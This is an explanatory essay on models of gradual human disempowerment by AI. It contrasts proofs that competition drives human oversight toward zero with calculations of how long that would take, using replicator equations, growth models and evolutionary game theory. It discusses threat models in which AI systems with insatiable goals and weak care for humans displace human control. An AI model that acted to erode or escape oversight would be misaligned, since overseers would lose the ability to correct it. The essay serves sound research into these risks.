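# Long-Run Equilibrium Versus Speed of Transition in Models of Human Disempowerment

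## What do long-run results about human disempowerment claim?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Economists, evolutionary theorists and AI safety researchers have built models that bear on this process, and some of them end with no human oversight of AI, or with people earning a share of income close to zero. These are long-run (or asymptotic) results, meaning that they describe where a model ends up as time, or another quantity such as computing power, grows without limit. Such a result can be correct without establishing whether the outcome is ten years away or a thousand. The difference matters a lot to anyone deciding what to do, because over a thousand years there would be many chances for wars, laws and inventions to change the process before it finished.

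### The argument from competition

Perhaps the plainest long-run claim in this field is that competition eventually removes all human oversight. The argument is that oversight adds expense and delay, because a firm must pay someone to read and approve an AI system's decisions, and the system waits while that person reads. A firm that drops the check can act faster and charge less, so it grows faster than rivals that keep it. The overseen share, meaning the fraction of activity that people still carry out under effective human oversight, therefore shrinks. As long as the cost difference lasts, the share keeps shrinking and does not level off above zero.

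The argument holds only if oversight costs more than it earns, everywhere and for as long as the process runs. This is a strong condition, since a check that catches expensive mistakes may pay for itself. A firm may also keep an unprofitable check because a regulator or an insurer will not let it trade without it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the competition argument part of a much wider thesis. A version appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even an autocrat has to keep the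 security forces willing to follow orders. Once AI does this work better or more cheaply, these systems need people less, and people have less power to steer them. Losses in one area then spread to others, for example when companies that profit from automation spend the profits on lobbying against limits to it. In the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

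The thesis relies on competition at several points. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand control to AI, and states that rely on people for defence or administration fall behind other states. Kulveit and colleagues write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

The paper presents these steps and its six core claims in prose. No equation links the need for human labour to the good behaviour of institutions, or measures how strongly losses in the economy lead to losses in politics. The only modelling is a sketched curve inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time, while wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The paper assumes this fixed time, so the curve illustrates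 a possible order of events but does not estimate their speed.

Without equations, it is also hard to tell whether the endpoint follows. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they argue for this without comparing the size of the opposing forces. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, was more tentative on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that AI will strengthen harmful competition but will also help people to see what is happening and to coordinate, and that it is not at all clear which effect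 wins in the long run.

Kulveit and colleagues commit to very little on timing and give no dates of their own. They expect that decision-makers will "soon" feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will "eventually" lose out. In their account, labour's share of GDP "gradually tends toward zero", from a level in the United States that has stayed near 60% for over a century. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that an erosion of this kind might take relatively long and still matter for policy now, since near-term choices may determine whether humanity goes down that track at all. That is a good reason to take an undated result seriously, but only if today's choices are hard to reverse, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

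### Equilibrium, stability and convergence time

A ball released near the rim of a bowl rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an equilibrium (economists often say "steady state"), a state that the ball does not leave once it is there. It is stable because the ball rolls back if nudged away. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also in equilibrium, but an unstable one, because the slightest nudge sends it off for good. The transition path is the sequence of positions between the rim and the bottom, and whatever happens along it is transient. The convergence time is how long the ball takes to come within a stated distance of the bottom.

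A ball settles at the same point in a bowl of honey as in an empty bowl, and that point is just as stable, but the ball takes far longer to get there. Someone who knows only the shape of the bowl can be certain where the ball will settle without knowing how long it will take.

In the competition argument, an economy in which every firm keeps its human checks is in an unstable equilibrium, like the ball on the upturned bowl. Once one firm drops the checks and prospers, the overseen share starts to fall from 100%. Zero oversight is the stable equilibrium. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the same test to AI systems. A population of systems that care about human interests is stable if less caring variants cannot spread when rare.

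The definition of convergence time needs the words "within a stated distance" because in many models the share approaches zero but never reaches it. The time to reach exactly zero is then infinite, even when the time to reach 1% is short.

### Which quantity goes to its limit

Several of the "long-run" results on humans and AI have no time variable. They describe what happens as some other quantity grows without limit, although the term "long-run" suggests that the quantity is time.

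*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models change over time. In its model, lineages of AI systems with shared weights and infrastructure reproduce from one generation to the next, and natural selection favours whichever behaviour gives the highest compounded growth over many generations. Selection may favour helping people if, after a failure that hits a whole lineage, people restore the helpful systems first. The model measures time in generations, so converting its results to years requires an assumption about how long an AI generation lasts, meaning one round of copying, modifying and replacing systems. A hundred generations last a century if each round takes a year, and just under two years if each takes a week.

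Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves that labour's share of GDP converges to zero as computing power grows without bound, given AI that can do all economically valuable work. The proof assumes that computing power grows but not how fast, so dating the result requires adding a growth path. Suppose that some threshold lies at a thousand times today's computing power. The economy reaches it in about ten years if the stock doubles every year, and in about a century if it doubles every decade. If growth levels off below the threshold, the economy never reaches it, and the theorem remains true. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, argue that the economy could settle with a bounded amount of computing power where the cost of automating a task falls slowly. They add that if computing grows more slowly than expected, the transition may matter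 much more than a "potentially long-delayed" final state.

Results stated in terms of AI capability are even harder to date. Mohseni shows that if an AI no longer needs people and has insatiable goals, then for people to stay as well off as they were before AI, its care for human welfare must approach perfection as its capability grows. Capability is a parameter in this model, with no equation for how it changes over time. Mohseni also assumes, rather than derives, that people's leverage over AI declines as capability rises. Predicting a date would therefore require assumptions about how fast capability grows and how steeply leverage falls as capability rises.

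The remaining limit concerns random disturbances and comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how habits spread when people copy whatever seems to work. A population that never makes mistakes can stay forever in any of several equilibria, including bad ones. If people occasionally err or experiment, enough errors will eventually coincide to move the population from one equilibrium to another, and over a very long time it will spend most of its time in the one that is hardest to leave. Theorists let the error rate shrink towards zero because this narrows the prediction, often to a single equilibrium. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies a closely related method to users and creators of AI systems. In that model, random switches of strategy are so rare that at most two strategies are ever present at once, and the calculation gives the average fraction of time the population spends in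 each uniform state. That fraction is informative about incentives, but it doesn't measure how long the population takes to reach a given state.

*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) explains that when errors are very rare, the time a population needs to escape the "wrong" equilibrium grows exponentially with the population's size. Assuming very rare errors therefore makes the prediction sharper but delays the event, in a large population far beyond any useful horizon. The paper also finds that the prediction can hold when errors are much more common. With an initial error rate of about 5%, the population in its model moved to the predicted equilibrium in some 20 to 50 periods, with each person reconsidering about once per period. The wait therefore depends on the actual size of the disturbances, or on how quickly they die down. *Waiting times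 in evolutionary dynamics with time-decreasing noise* (2015) shows that the expected wait can remain finite even when disturbances fade over time.

### What a date requires

Modellers still have good reasons to work with equilibria. They can usually find one by setting the rate of change to zero and solving, often in a few lines of algebra, whereas tracing the path usually requires solving the equations of motion on a computer, with a number for every parameter. Many equilibria also don't depend on where the process began. This is useful because nobody knows what fraction of the world's decisions is under effective human oversight today, and a result that holds for any starting fraction doesn't require that number. However, the date at which a process reaches a given point does depend partly on where it started.

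Predicting when disempowerment becomes a problem requires a rate of change, a starting state and a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that people effectively oversee 80% of some activity, that this share halves every five years, and that trouble begins when it reaches 10%. That takes fifteen years. If the share halves every twenty years instead, it takes sixty. If the share halves every five years but is really 20% today, it takes five. If the original assumptions hold but trouble begins at 1%, it takes nearly thirty-two. The share approaches zero in the long run in all of these cases, so the long-run result alone can't determine the date.

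Kulveit and colleagues supply none of the three numbers. They acknowledge part of this gap by listing the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" among the questions for future research, and they propose things to measure, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also distinguish two thresholds. In relative disempowerment people stay rich but lose influence, and in absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs. A long time could separate the two. Duvenaud said in an 80,000 Hours interview that people might live comfortably in luxury apartments for a long period while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce.

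Some writers treat delay as almost irrelevant. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, finds standard remedies insufficient because in simulation they postpone the endpoint without changing it. The value of postponement depends on what people could do with the extra years, which an equilibrium analysis does not address.

Some researchers do give dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. In the Wiblin interview, recorded on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud gave a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still be alive.

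An estimate like this can be shown wrong by a known year, unlike a claim that something will happen "eventually". It is still a personal judgement rather than a model's output, and it has varied. The title of another 2025 interview, Shapira's *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gives a different figure. The estimate also doesn't date the gradual process, because when Wiblin asked how the risk divides between sudden and gradual causes, Duvenaud gave one figure for both. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment gets partway before an alignment failure or a much faster takeover cuts it short.

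Duvenaud's probability of doom also depends heavily on what counts as doom. Duvenaud expects competition to replace humanity with something that cares about little besides growth, and counts that as doom even if the successors are fairly interesting. When asked for the probability if a flourishing of competing non-human minds counted as a good future, Duvenaud said 5–10%.

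## How is the time to convergence worked out?

The competition argument can be expressed as a calculation using two growth rates. Suppose banks approve some loans with effective human oversight and others without it. Overseen lending grows at a rate h per year and unoverseen lending at a faster rate a. The difference, s = a − h, is the selection strength. If overseen lending grows 3% a year and unoverseen lending grows 8%, s = 0.05.

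### From growth rates to years

The overseen share x falls when overseen lending grows more slowly than lending as a whole. Lending as a whole grows at xh + (1 − x)a, since each kind counts in proportion to its share. Subtracting this from h leaves −s(1 − x), which is the proportional rate of change of x. Multiplying by x gives the change itself:

dx/dt = −s·x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation for two types. In the general version, a population can contain any number of types, and each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) traces the general version back to 1978.

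The factor x(1 − x) is small when x is near 100% or near zero, so the share follows an S-shaped curve. With s = 0.05, it falls by about 0.05 percentage points a year at 99%, by 0.45 points at 90% and by 1.25 points at 50%. Someone who watched only the early years would see little change, even though the underlying advantage is the same throughout.

Switching from shares to odds turns the curve into a straight line. The odds are the ratio of overseen to unoverseen lending, x/(1 − x), so a share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The top of this ratio grows at h and the bottom at a, so the ratio shrinks at rate s, and its natural logarithm (the log odds) falls by exactly s every year. The time from a starting share x₀ to a later share x₁ is therefore the difference in log odds divided by s:

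T = [ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) − ln(x₁/(1 − x₁))] / s

Only the gap between the growth rates affects the shares, because growth common to both practices cancels out. A practice's share can therefore fall sharply while its volume rises. At the rates above, overseen lending would be about 14 times larger after 88 years, but its share of the total would have fallen from 90% to 10%.

Biologists use the same arithmetic for things they can count. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives s for two competing cell lines as the difference between their growth rates, if both grow exponentially and do not interact. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* applies it to coronavirus variants. It plots the logarithm of the ratio of a new variant to a reference variant over time and takes s as the slope. A variant takes 4.4/s to go from 10% to 90%, which is 44 days when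 s = 0.1 per day.

A fall in oversight from 90% to 10% uses the same calculation as a rise from 10% to 90%. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81, and ln 81 ≈ 4.39. The values of s below are illustrative; measuring s would require data from real markets and organisations.

| Selection strength s (per year) | Years from 90% to 10% | Further years to 1% | Further years to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
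| 0.01 | 439 | 240 | 231 |
| 0.05 | 88 | 48 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every row has the same stable equilibrium, zero oversight, whether the fall takes four years or four centuries.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors in s than to moderate errors in today's overseen share, which only add or subtract some years. Starting from 80% instead of 90% shortens the time by 0.81/s, or 16 of the 88 years at s = 0.05. An error in s rescales the whole estimate, so if the true value is four times higher, the 88 years become 22.

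### "Almost all" and "all"

People who agree about the process can disagree by decades about when it finishes if they use different thresholds for "finished", as the last two columns of the table show. At s = 0.05, oversight reaches 10% after 88 years, 1% after 136 and 0.1% after 182. Each further tenfold reduction takes about another 46 years, and the share never reaches exactly zero. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model also has this feature because it computes population sizes as logarithms, so a population can become extremely small but never disappears.

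Real activity comes in whole units, so there would eventually be a last overseen firm. If a million firms of equal size do the lending, the overseen share in the equation takes about 232 years to fall from 10% to one firm in a million, again with s = 0.05. The equation is unreliable by then because it assumes an infinitely large population, while what happens to a single firm depends heavily on chance.

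For most purposes, "almost all" is the more useful target. A society that oversees only 1% of its decisions has probably lost most of the benefit of oversight, unless that 1% includes the decisions that matter most, such as the use of weapons. The share alone can't show whether it does, because it weights all decisions equally.

### A practice that starts rare

The table starts with 10% of activity already without oversight, but a new practice usually starts with a much smaller share. From a small starting share q, a practice takes about ln(1/q)/s years to reach one half. With s = 0.05, this is 92 years from 1%, 138 years from 0.1%, and 276 years from one in a million. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds 2.3/s years, or 46 years here.

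Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this delay the "seed penalty". Their model starts just after a change in the environment, when a small part of the population already behaves in the way that is now best and everyone else follows the old behaviour. If natural selection is the only force, the expected wait grows with the logarithm of the adapted group's rarity, divided by its growth advantage. In their numerical example, one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted, with an advantage of 0.081 per generation, so rarity alone accounts for roughly ln(10,000)/0.081 ≈ 114 generations. Consistent with this, the population in their simulations needs about 125 generations to recover 90% of the growth it loses through outdated behaviour, and only about 35 more to recover 99.9%. In the coevolution paper, they prove a lower bound of the same form on the time a rare AI type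 needs to overtake a common one.

Selection can't spread a better practice until somebody tries it, so the time to convergence starts with the first attempt.

Rarity also makes the process hard to observe, because there are few cases to count for most of the time it takes. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* suggests that modellers simulating the spread of a gene can measure the slope of the log odds over two or three years, when the gene is already fairly common, and extend the straight line to the whole process. Someone could do the same for oversight with a few years of good data. But the line stays straight only if the advantage does not depend on how common each practice is.

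### An advantage that fades

The selection coefficient s is often not constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* derives a constant s for organisms that do not affect each other's growth, but competing firms do. As a result, activity overseen by humans may retreat to areas where customers will pay for a human check, perhaps surgery or criminal trials. The oversight that remains would then be less of a commercial handicap than the oversight that has disappeared.

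Suppose that the advantage of dropping oversight is proportional to the share still overseen, so that s = kx, where k is the advantage when nearly everything is overseen. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −k·x²(1 − x)

Once x is small, 1 − x is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly −kx². The reciprocal 1/x then rises by k every year, because its rate of change is −(dx/dt)/x². Starting from a small share x₀, this gives

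x(t) ≈ x₀ / (1 + k·x₀·t)

After a long time the share is close to 1/(kt). This is a power law, so each halving takes as long as the whole process up to that point. If s is constant, the decline near zero is exponential, and every halving takes the same time, 0.69/s.

The equilibrium is zero whether or not s is constant, but the time taken to approach it differs greatly at the bottom of the curve. Under the full equation, the time taken is the change in 1/x plus the change in log odds, all divided by k. With k = 0.2, the fall from 90% to 10% takes 66 years, compared with 22 for a constant s of 0.2. The fall from 10% to 1% takes another 462 years instead of 12, and the fall from 1% to 0.1% takes about 4,500 instead of 12.

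Geneticists know this pattern from recessive lethal mutations, which kill only individuals that inherit two copies. As the mutation gets rarer, nearly all copies are in healthy carriers, where selection has no effect on them. The guide to *1LocusSim*, a program that simulates selection on a single gene, gives the same formula with k = 1. A mutation that starts at 50% of the gene's copies still makes up 14% after five generations. If a single copy also halved its carrier's fitness, the mutation's share would fall to 1.6% in that time.

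If the advantage of firms without oversight fades but doesn't reverse, only the speed of the transition changes. If overseen firms do better than their rivals once oversight is scarce, the long-run equilibrium changes too, and the two practices settle at whatever share makes them equally profitable. Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe the opposite case, in which each type does better when it is common, and the starting share determines which one wins. The two-type equation therefore allows outcomes other than a total loss of oversight.

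### Oversight that keeps coming back

Regulators, courts and insurers sometimes restore checks that firms have dropped. Suppose that each year they bring a fraction m of unoverseen activity back under human oversight. This adds m(1 − x) to the equation, which becomes

dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − s·x)

The overseen share of lending, x, now stops falling at m/s, as long as m is smaller than s. With s = 0.05 and m = 0.005, meaning that one in 200 unoverseen loans returns to oversight each year, a tenth of lending stays overseen permanently. With s = 0.2 and the same m, 2.5% stays overseen. Similarly, harmful mutations persist in populations because new ones keep appearing while selection removes the old.

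If the advantage also fades in proportion to x, the residue is larger. It equals the square root of m/k, which is about 32% when k = 0.05 and m = 0.005.

Hofbauer and Sigmund use a small constant inflow of every type as a mathematical device, which also prevents any type from reaching zero while the inflow lasts. The claim that competition removes all oversight therefore requires that nobody ever reintroduces any, which is hard to believe. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that competition removes almost all oversight. If 2.5% remained, the theorem's conclusion would be false, but few people would be reassured.

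### Selection that speeds up

So far s has either stayed constant or fallen, but there are also reasons to expect it to rise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI systems will act faster, and in more complex ways, than an unaided person can verify. A human check would then hold a firm back more each year. The paper adds that automating routine work removes the experience through which junior staff learn to verify, so competent reviewers would also become scarcer.

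When s changes over time, the log odds fall by the integral of s over that time. Suppose s starts at 0.01 and doubles every five years. The fall from 90% to 10% then takes about 30 years, compared with 439 years if s stays at 0.01.

The path to 10% looks harmless for a long time. After ten years the share has fallen only from 90% to 88%. An analyst who extended that decade's average rate would predict another 193 years until the share reaches 10%, but it takes only 20. After twenty years, two thirds of the total time, the share is still 75%. Slow change so far is therefore weak evidence that change will stay slow, unless there is some reason to think that the advantage is stable.

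The doubling is an assumption, and better tools for checking could lower s instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes amplifying human abilities so that people's judgement stays useful. It is also hard for s to keep doubling for long through growth alone. By year 30 of the illustration, s has reached 0.64, so unoverseen lending nearly doubles every year relative to overseen lending. A bank would struggle to win customers that quickly, although it could drop its own checks almost immediately.

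### Copying instead of outgrowing

In the derivation above, no firm changes its practice, so the overseen share falls only because some firms expand faster than others. Most real managers, however, can copy a more profitable rival.

Copying can lead to the same equation. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) analyses a model in which two randomly chosen individuals compare their latest payoffs. Only the one who did worse may copy the other, with a probability proportional to the gap. In a very large population, the shares follow the replicator equation, apart from a change in the time scale. The curve keeps its S shape, but s now depends on how often people compare themselves with others and how strongly they react to a given gap. It no longer stands for a difference in growth rates.

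Imitation can greatly shorten the process. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a rule called "imitate the better", under which people copy anyone who is doing better, by however little. The size of the advantage then has no effect on the speed, and s is the number of comparisons per year. Suppose that oversight reduces a firm's annual growth by one percentage point. If unequal growth is the only cause of change, the fall from 90% to 10% takes 439 years. If each manager looks at one rival a year and copies any practice that pays better, it takes 4.4 years. With one comparison a month, it takes less than five months.

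Managers who can work out the best practice for themselves don't need a rival to copy. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this best response. If every manager reconsiders once a year on average, the overseen share x follows dx/dt = −x and falls from 90% to 10% in 2.2 years. The equation no longer contains the factor 1 − x, so rarity doesn't delay the spread of a new practice, which can begin even when nobody uses it yet.

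*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) places these rules on one scale, the intensity of selection. At zero intensity, people copy at random. At moderate intensity, they usually move to the better strategy but sometimes to a worse one. As intensity grows without limit, the rule becomes best response. The paper equates an intensity of one with the replicator equation. Fontanari disputes the general form of that claim because the copying rule does not respond in proportion to the payoff gap. When the payoff gap between two practices is fixed, though, the disagreement barely affects the method, because the log odds still fall in a straight line and only the slope is in question.

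Lo and Zhao show how much faster a population adapts when its members can change. With selection alone, removing 99% of the lost growth takes about 145 generations in their example. If members of the outdated group also learn, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passing on what they learned, it takes 22. If they also generate one variant of their behaviour per generation before learning, it takes 6.2. The expected wait also stays below a fixed limit however rare the adapted type is at the start. These figures optimistically assume that every attempt moves in the right direction, but the seed penalty disappears because the old type can change instead of having to be replaced.

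Oversight can decline because firms without it grow while firms with it fail, or because firms copy rivals that have dropped it. Which mechanism is at work affects what counts as evidence about s. A study of how fast firms without oversight grow and firms with it fail would miss every firm that stays in business and stops checking. For copying to happen, a manager has to see that the rival's practice is profitable, and the firm's contracts, its insurance and the law have to allow it.

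## What have economics and ecology learned about slow convergence?

By the 1960s economists had proved many times that a growing economy settles into a long-run equilibrium, but they had few estimates of how long this takes. Atkinson (1969), in *The Timescale of Economic Models*, pointed out that a model also predicts the speed of convergence. Comparing that speed with history is therefore an extra test of the model, which economists who looked only at the equilibrium were not using.

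Atkinson was building on work by Ryuzo Sato and Kazuo Sato. In 1963, Ryuzo Sato asked how long an economy takes to adjust after a change in fiscal policy alters the savings rate. Using parameters from American data, he calculated that the capital stock would cover 10% of the distance to its new equilibrium in 4 years, 50% in 30 years, 70% in 50 years and 90% in 100 years. Kazuo Sato replied in 1966 that the adjustment could be much faster. *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model* (King and Rebelo, 1989) recounts the dispute.

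### How long growth models take

In the Solow model, the standard starting point for growth theory, households save a fixed share of income and firms turn the savings into machines and buildings. Let k be capital per worker, adjusted for rising productivity. Population growth n and productivity growth g dilute k, and wear reduces it at a rate δ. Saving adds to k, but with diminishing returns, because 1% more capital yields only α% more output, where α is capital's share of income, roughly one third.

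Suppose k is 1% above its equilibrium. The losses are then 1% larger than they would be at equilibrium, while saving is only α% larger. The gap therefore closes at a yearly rate of

(1 − α)(n + g + δ)

With α = 1/3 and n + g + δ = 0.08, the rate is 5.3% a year and the half-life, the time needed to close half the gap, is 13 years.

Ryuzo Sato left out wear. If the labour force grows 1.5% a year and productivity 2%, the convergence rate is 2.3%, and the formula gives 4.5, 30, 52 and 99 years for the four distances, almost exactly his own figures. Kazuo Sato's point was that adding wear of 10% a year cuts the half-life from 30 years to under 8. But this holds only if households save a share of everything the economy produces. If firms first replace whatever has worn out, and households save a share of income on top of that, wear drops out of the equation and the half-life is 30 years again.

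The savings rate does not appear in the formula. It determines how rich the economy ends up, but not how quickly it gets there.

Estimates of the speed of convergence also disagree. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated in 1992 that economies close about 2% of the gap each year, a half-life of 35 years. Caselli and colleagues argued in 1996 that statistical biases had pulled such estimates down, and put the rate at about 10%, a half-life of 7 years. Counting education as a kind of capital could explain a slow rate. It raises α to about two thirds and, with the other numbers unchanged, the half-life to 26 years. By the same formula, an economy that came to rely more on machines and less on labour would approach its equilibrium more slowly. Rappaport notes in *Is the Speed of Convergence Constant?* that standard models usually predict that convergence slows as a country nears its equilibrium, but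 finds signs in the data that it speeds up.

King and Rebelo applied the kind of test that Atkinson had in mind. They replaced the fixed savings rate with households that plan ahead. These households save more when capital is scarce and returns are high, so the transition is fast unless people are very unwilling to shift spending from one year to another. Japan's output per person rose from 19% of the American level in 1950 to 74% in 1980. If Japan was only rebuilding lost capital out of its own savings, the model implies that its interest rate in 1950 should have been nearly 500%. The actual rate was nowhere near that, so something other than a slow return to equilibrium must explain most of Japan's growth, which studying the equilibrium alone could not have shown.

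King and Rebelo describe an experiment in which Atkinson used a model where technical change eventually drives capital's share of income to zero, yet the model was consistent with the small movements in that share over periods of a hundred years. This bears even more directly on human disempowerment, where the claim is that labour's share tends to zero. A model with that endpoint can likewise be consistent with a century of stable labour shares, so proving the endpoint doesn't show that the share will move noticeably within a century.

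Later work has found similar delays in different models. *When is the long run?* (Gallo, 2022) studies two models in which demand, rather than saving, drives growth. In each, the growth rate of spending that does not depend on current income, such as government purchases, rises permanently from 2.5% to 3.5% a year. One economy takes about 50 years to settle and the other about 30. In the slower one, investment's share of output peaks after more than 25 years, then falls below its new equilibrium before rising again.

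The speed of convergence in these models depends mainly on how strongly firms adjust investment when they have too much or too little capacity. The strength of this reaction does not appear in the formulas for the equilibrium, and Gallo says it is the number with the weakest evidence. In the slower model, a stronger reaction brings the economy near its equilibrium sooner but leaves it still oscillating after 70 years. With a weak reaction, the path to equilibrium can require factories to run above 100% of capacity, so the economy cannot follow it even though the equilibrium itself is feasible.

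Gallo draws on the economist Joan Robinson, who thought it absurd to expect that the equilibrium implied by today's conditions will one day arrive. Over 30 or 50 years the conditions change, and the equilibrium moves with them.

### A good equilibrium with the wrong speed

The richest 1% of Americans have increased their share of national income by at least five percentage points since the 1970s. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) tested economists' well-established model of high incomes against that rise. In the model, each worker's pay changes by a random percentage every year, with the same odds for rich and poor. Workers retire at a constant rate and young ones replace them. In the long run this produces a Pareto distribution, in which the top 0.1% are as far ahead of the top 1% as the top 1% are ahead of the top 10%. Real incomes follow much the same pattern.

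If pay becomes more volatile, the equilibrium becomes more unequal. Gabaix and colleagues prove that, if incomes have no floor, the gap between the actual distribution and the new equilibrium shrinks at the retirement rate. With working lives of 30 years on average, half the gap remains after about 20 years. The top of the distribution converges more slowly. The gap in average income takes around 40 years to halve, and gaps in statistics that give more weight to the very rich take up to 100.

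A simplified version without random changes shows why. Suppose pay starts to grow 2.2% a year, faster than before, and newcomers all start at the same wage. Someone who enters the labour market after the change would need 105 years to reach ten times that wage. Until then, everyone above that level moves up at the same rate, so the relative gaps between them stay the same.

When Gabaix and colleagues raised the volatility of pay in the model from 10% to about 16% a year, starting in 1973, inequality rose far less than it had in the data. The gap was smaller for wages alone than for total income, but it didn't close. The model's equilibrium had fit the data for decades, but its transition was too slow.

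Two changes make it fast enough. One is to let some people, such as successful founders, have short bursts of very rapid growth. In the simulation, these bursts last six years on average, and raising growth during them by eight percentage points reproduces the American rise. The authors call the exercise suggestive because nobody has good estimates of how long such bursts last.

The other change raises high incomes proportionally more than low ones. Suppose that pay equals skill raised to some power, and that a new technology increases the power from 1 to 1.1. Somebody who earned 10 now earns 12.6, and somebody who earned 100 now earns 158. The income distribution changes immediately because the new pay rule applies to everyone at once, without waiting for workers to move up or retire.

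### Waiting for mistakes to coincide

Turnover is slow but steady. When people want to do what others do, however, a population can stay in one equilibrium for a very long time and then leave it within a few rounds. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, gives the example of a society where people seal contracts with a handshake, although written contracts would serve everyone better. A person who insists on a written contract when the other side expects a handshake fails to make a deal.

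Suppose a deal is worth 2 to each side if both want it in writing, 1 if both rely on a handshake, and nothing if they disagree. Writing is then the better choice once more than a third of other people use it. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 how rare mistakes select one equilibrium in games of this kind over the very long run. The selected equilibrium is the practice that is safer when a person is unsure what others will do. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* explains that the safer practice need not be the more profitable one, though in this example writing is both.

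A population can take a very long time to reach its predicted long-run outcome, and the wait grows rapidly with the population's size. Suppose that everyone deals with everyone else and reconsiders once per period, and that each person asks for a written contract by mistake 5% of the time. In a group of nine, three people must make this mistake in the same period for the group to switch to written contracts, which takes about 120 periods on average. A group of 30 needs ten simultaneous mistakes and waits about 860,000 periods, while a group of 90 needs thirty and waits around 3 × 10¹⁶. The predicted long-run outcome is the same for all three groups, but the wait in large groups is so long that Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what people do in large, evenly mixed populations.

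Ellison also found that the answer changes when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 90 people are in a circle and each makes contracts only with the person on either side. Two adjacent people who make the mistake together are now enough to start the switch to paper, because half of each one's neighbours then want paper, which is above the one-third threshold. With the same 5% error rate, such a pair appears within about five periods on average. The practice then spreads by one person in each direction per period and covers the circle in at most 44 more periods. A larger circle takes no longer, because more pairs start at the same time in different places.

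Kreindler and Young obtained fast convergence without any neighbourhoods. In their model people make a mistake less often when it costs them more. Each person who adopts the written contract makes it a little less costly for the next person to try, so mistakes become more common just as they become useful. For the contract example, if x is the share of people who use written contracts, a person who reconsiders chooses writing with probability

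p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(3x − 1)))

where β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. Setting β = 2.94 gives an error rate of 5% when nobody yet uses writing. In a very large population x changes at the rate p(x) − x, and the share reaches 90% in about 15 periods. Kreindler and Young likewise find that the waits in their model are comparable to those in models where people deal only with neighbours. With errors that stayed at 5% regardless of cost, a population that size would in practice never have moved.

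The size of the advantage matters just as much. If a written contract is worth 1.5 instead of 2, the 3 in the formula becomes 2.5, and the share stalls at about 10%. Writing still prevails in the long run, but only after a rare coincidence pushes the share past that point. An advantage above roughly 74% removes the stall. Young therefore expects norms to change in large jumps, because a major improvement can arrive and spread before a minor one catches on.

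Young counts a practice as spreading quickly only if the expected time for it to reach a high share of the population, and stay there, has an upper limit that doesn't rise with population size. The practice fails this test if people make too few mistakes, because it never catches on, or too many, because people keep drifting away from it. Small, close-knit groups help even if not everyone belongs to one, since a practice that takes hold in some groups can spread to everyone else. In *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) went further and proved an upper limit on the waiting time that does not depend on the network's structure, which is useful because researchers rarely know who is connected to whom.

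Human oversight may be partly a convention of this kind. A company may keep a human signature on its loan decisions because its auditor, insurer and trading partners all expect one. Being the only company to drop the signature could then be costly, even if every party would save money by dropping it together. If so, oversight could last much longer than the replicator equation implies and then disappear much faster, starting in an industry whose members deal mostly with each other.

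### Ecosystems that only look settled

Ecologists can mistake a slow transition for an equilibrium. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings et al., 2018) describes systems that stay in an apparently stable state for dozens of generations and then shift to another, although their surroundings have not changed. The system's own slow dynamics can cause the shift, so someone who looks for a recent shock may find none.

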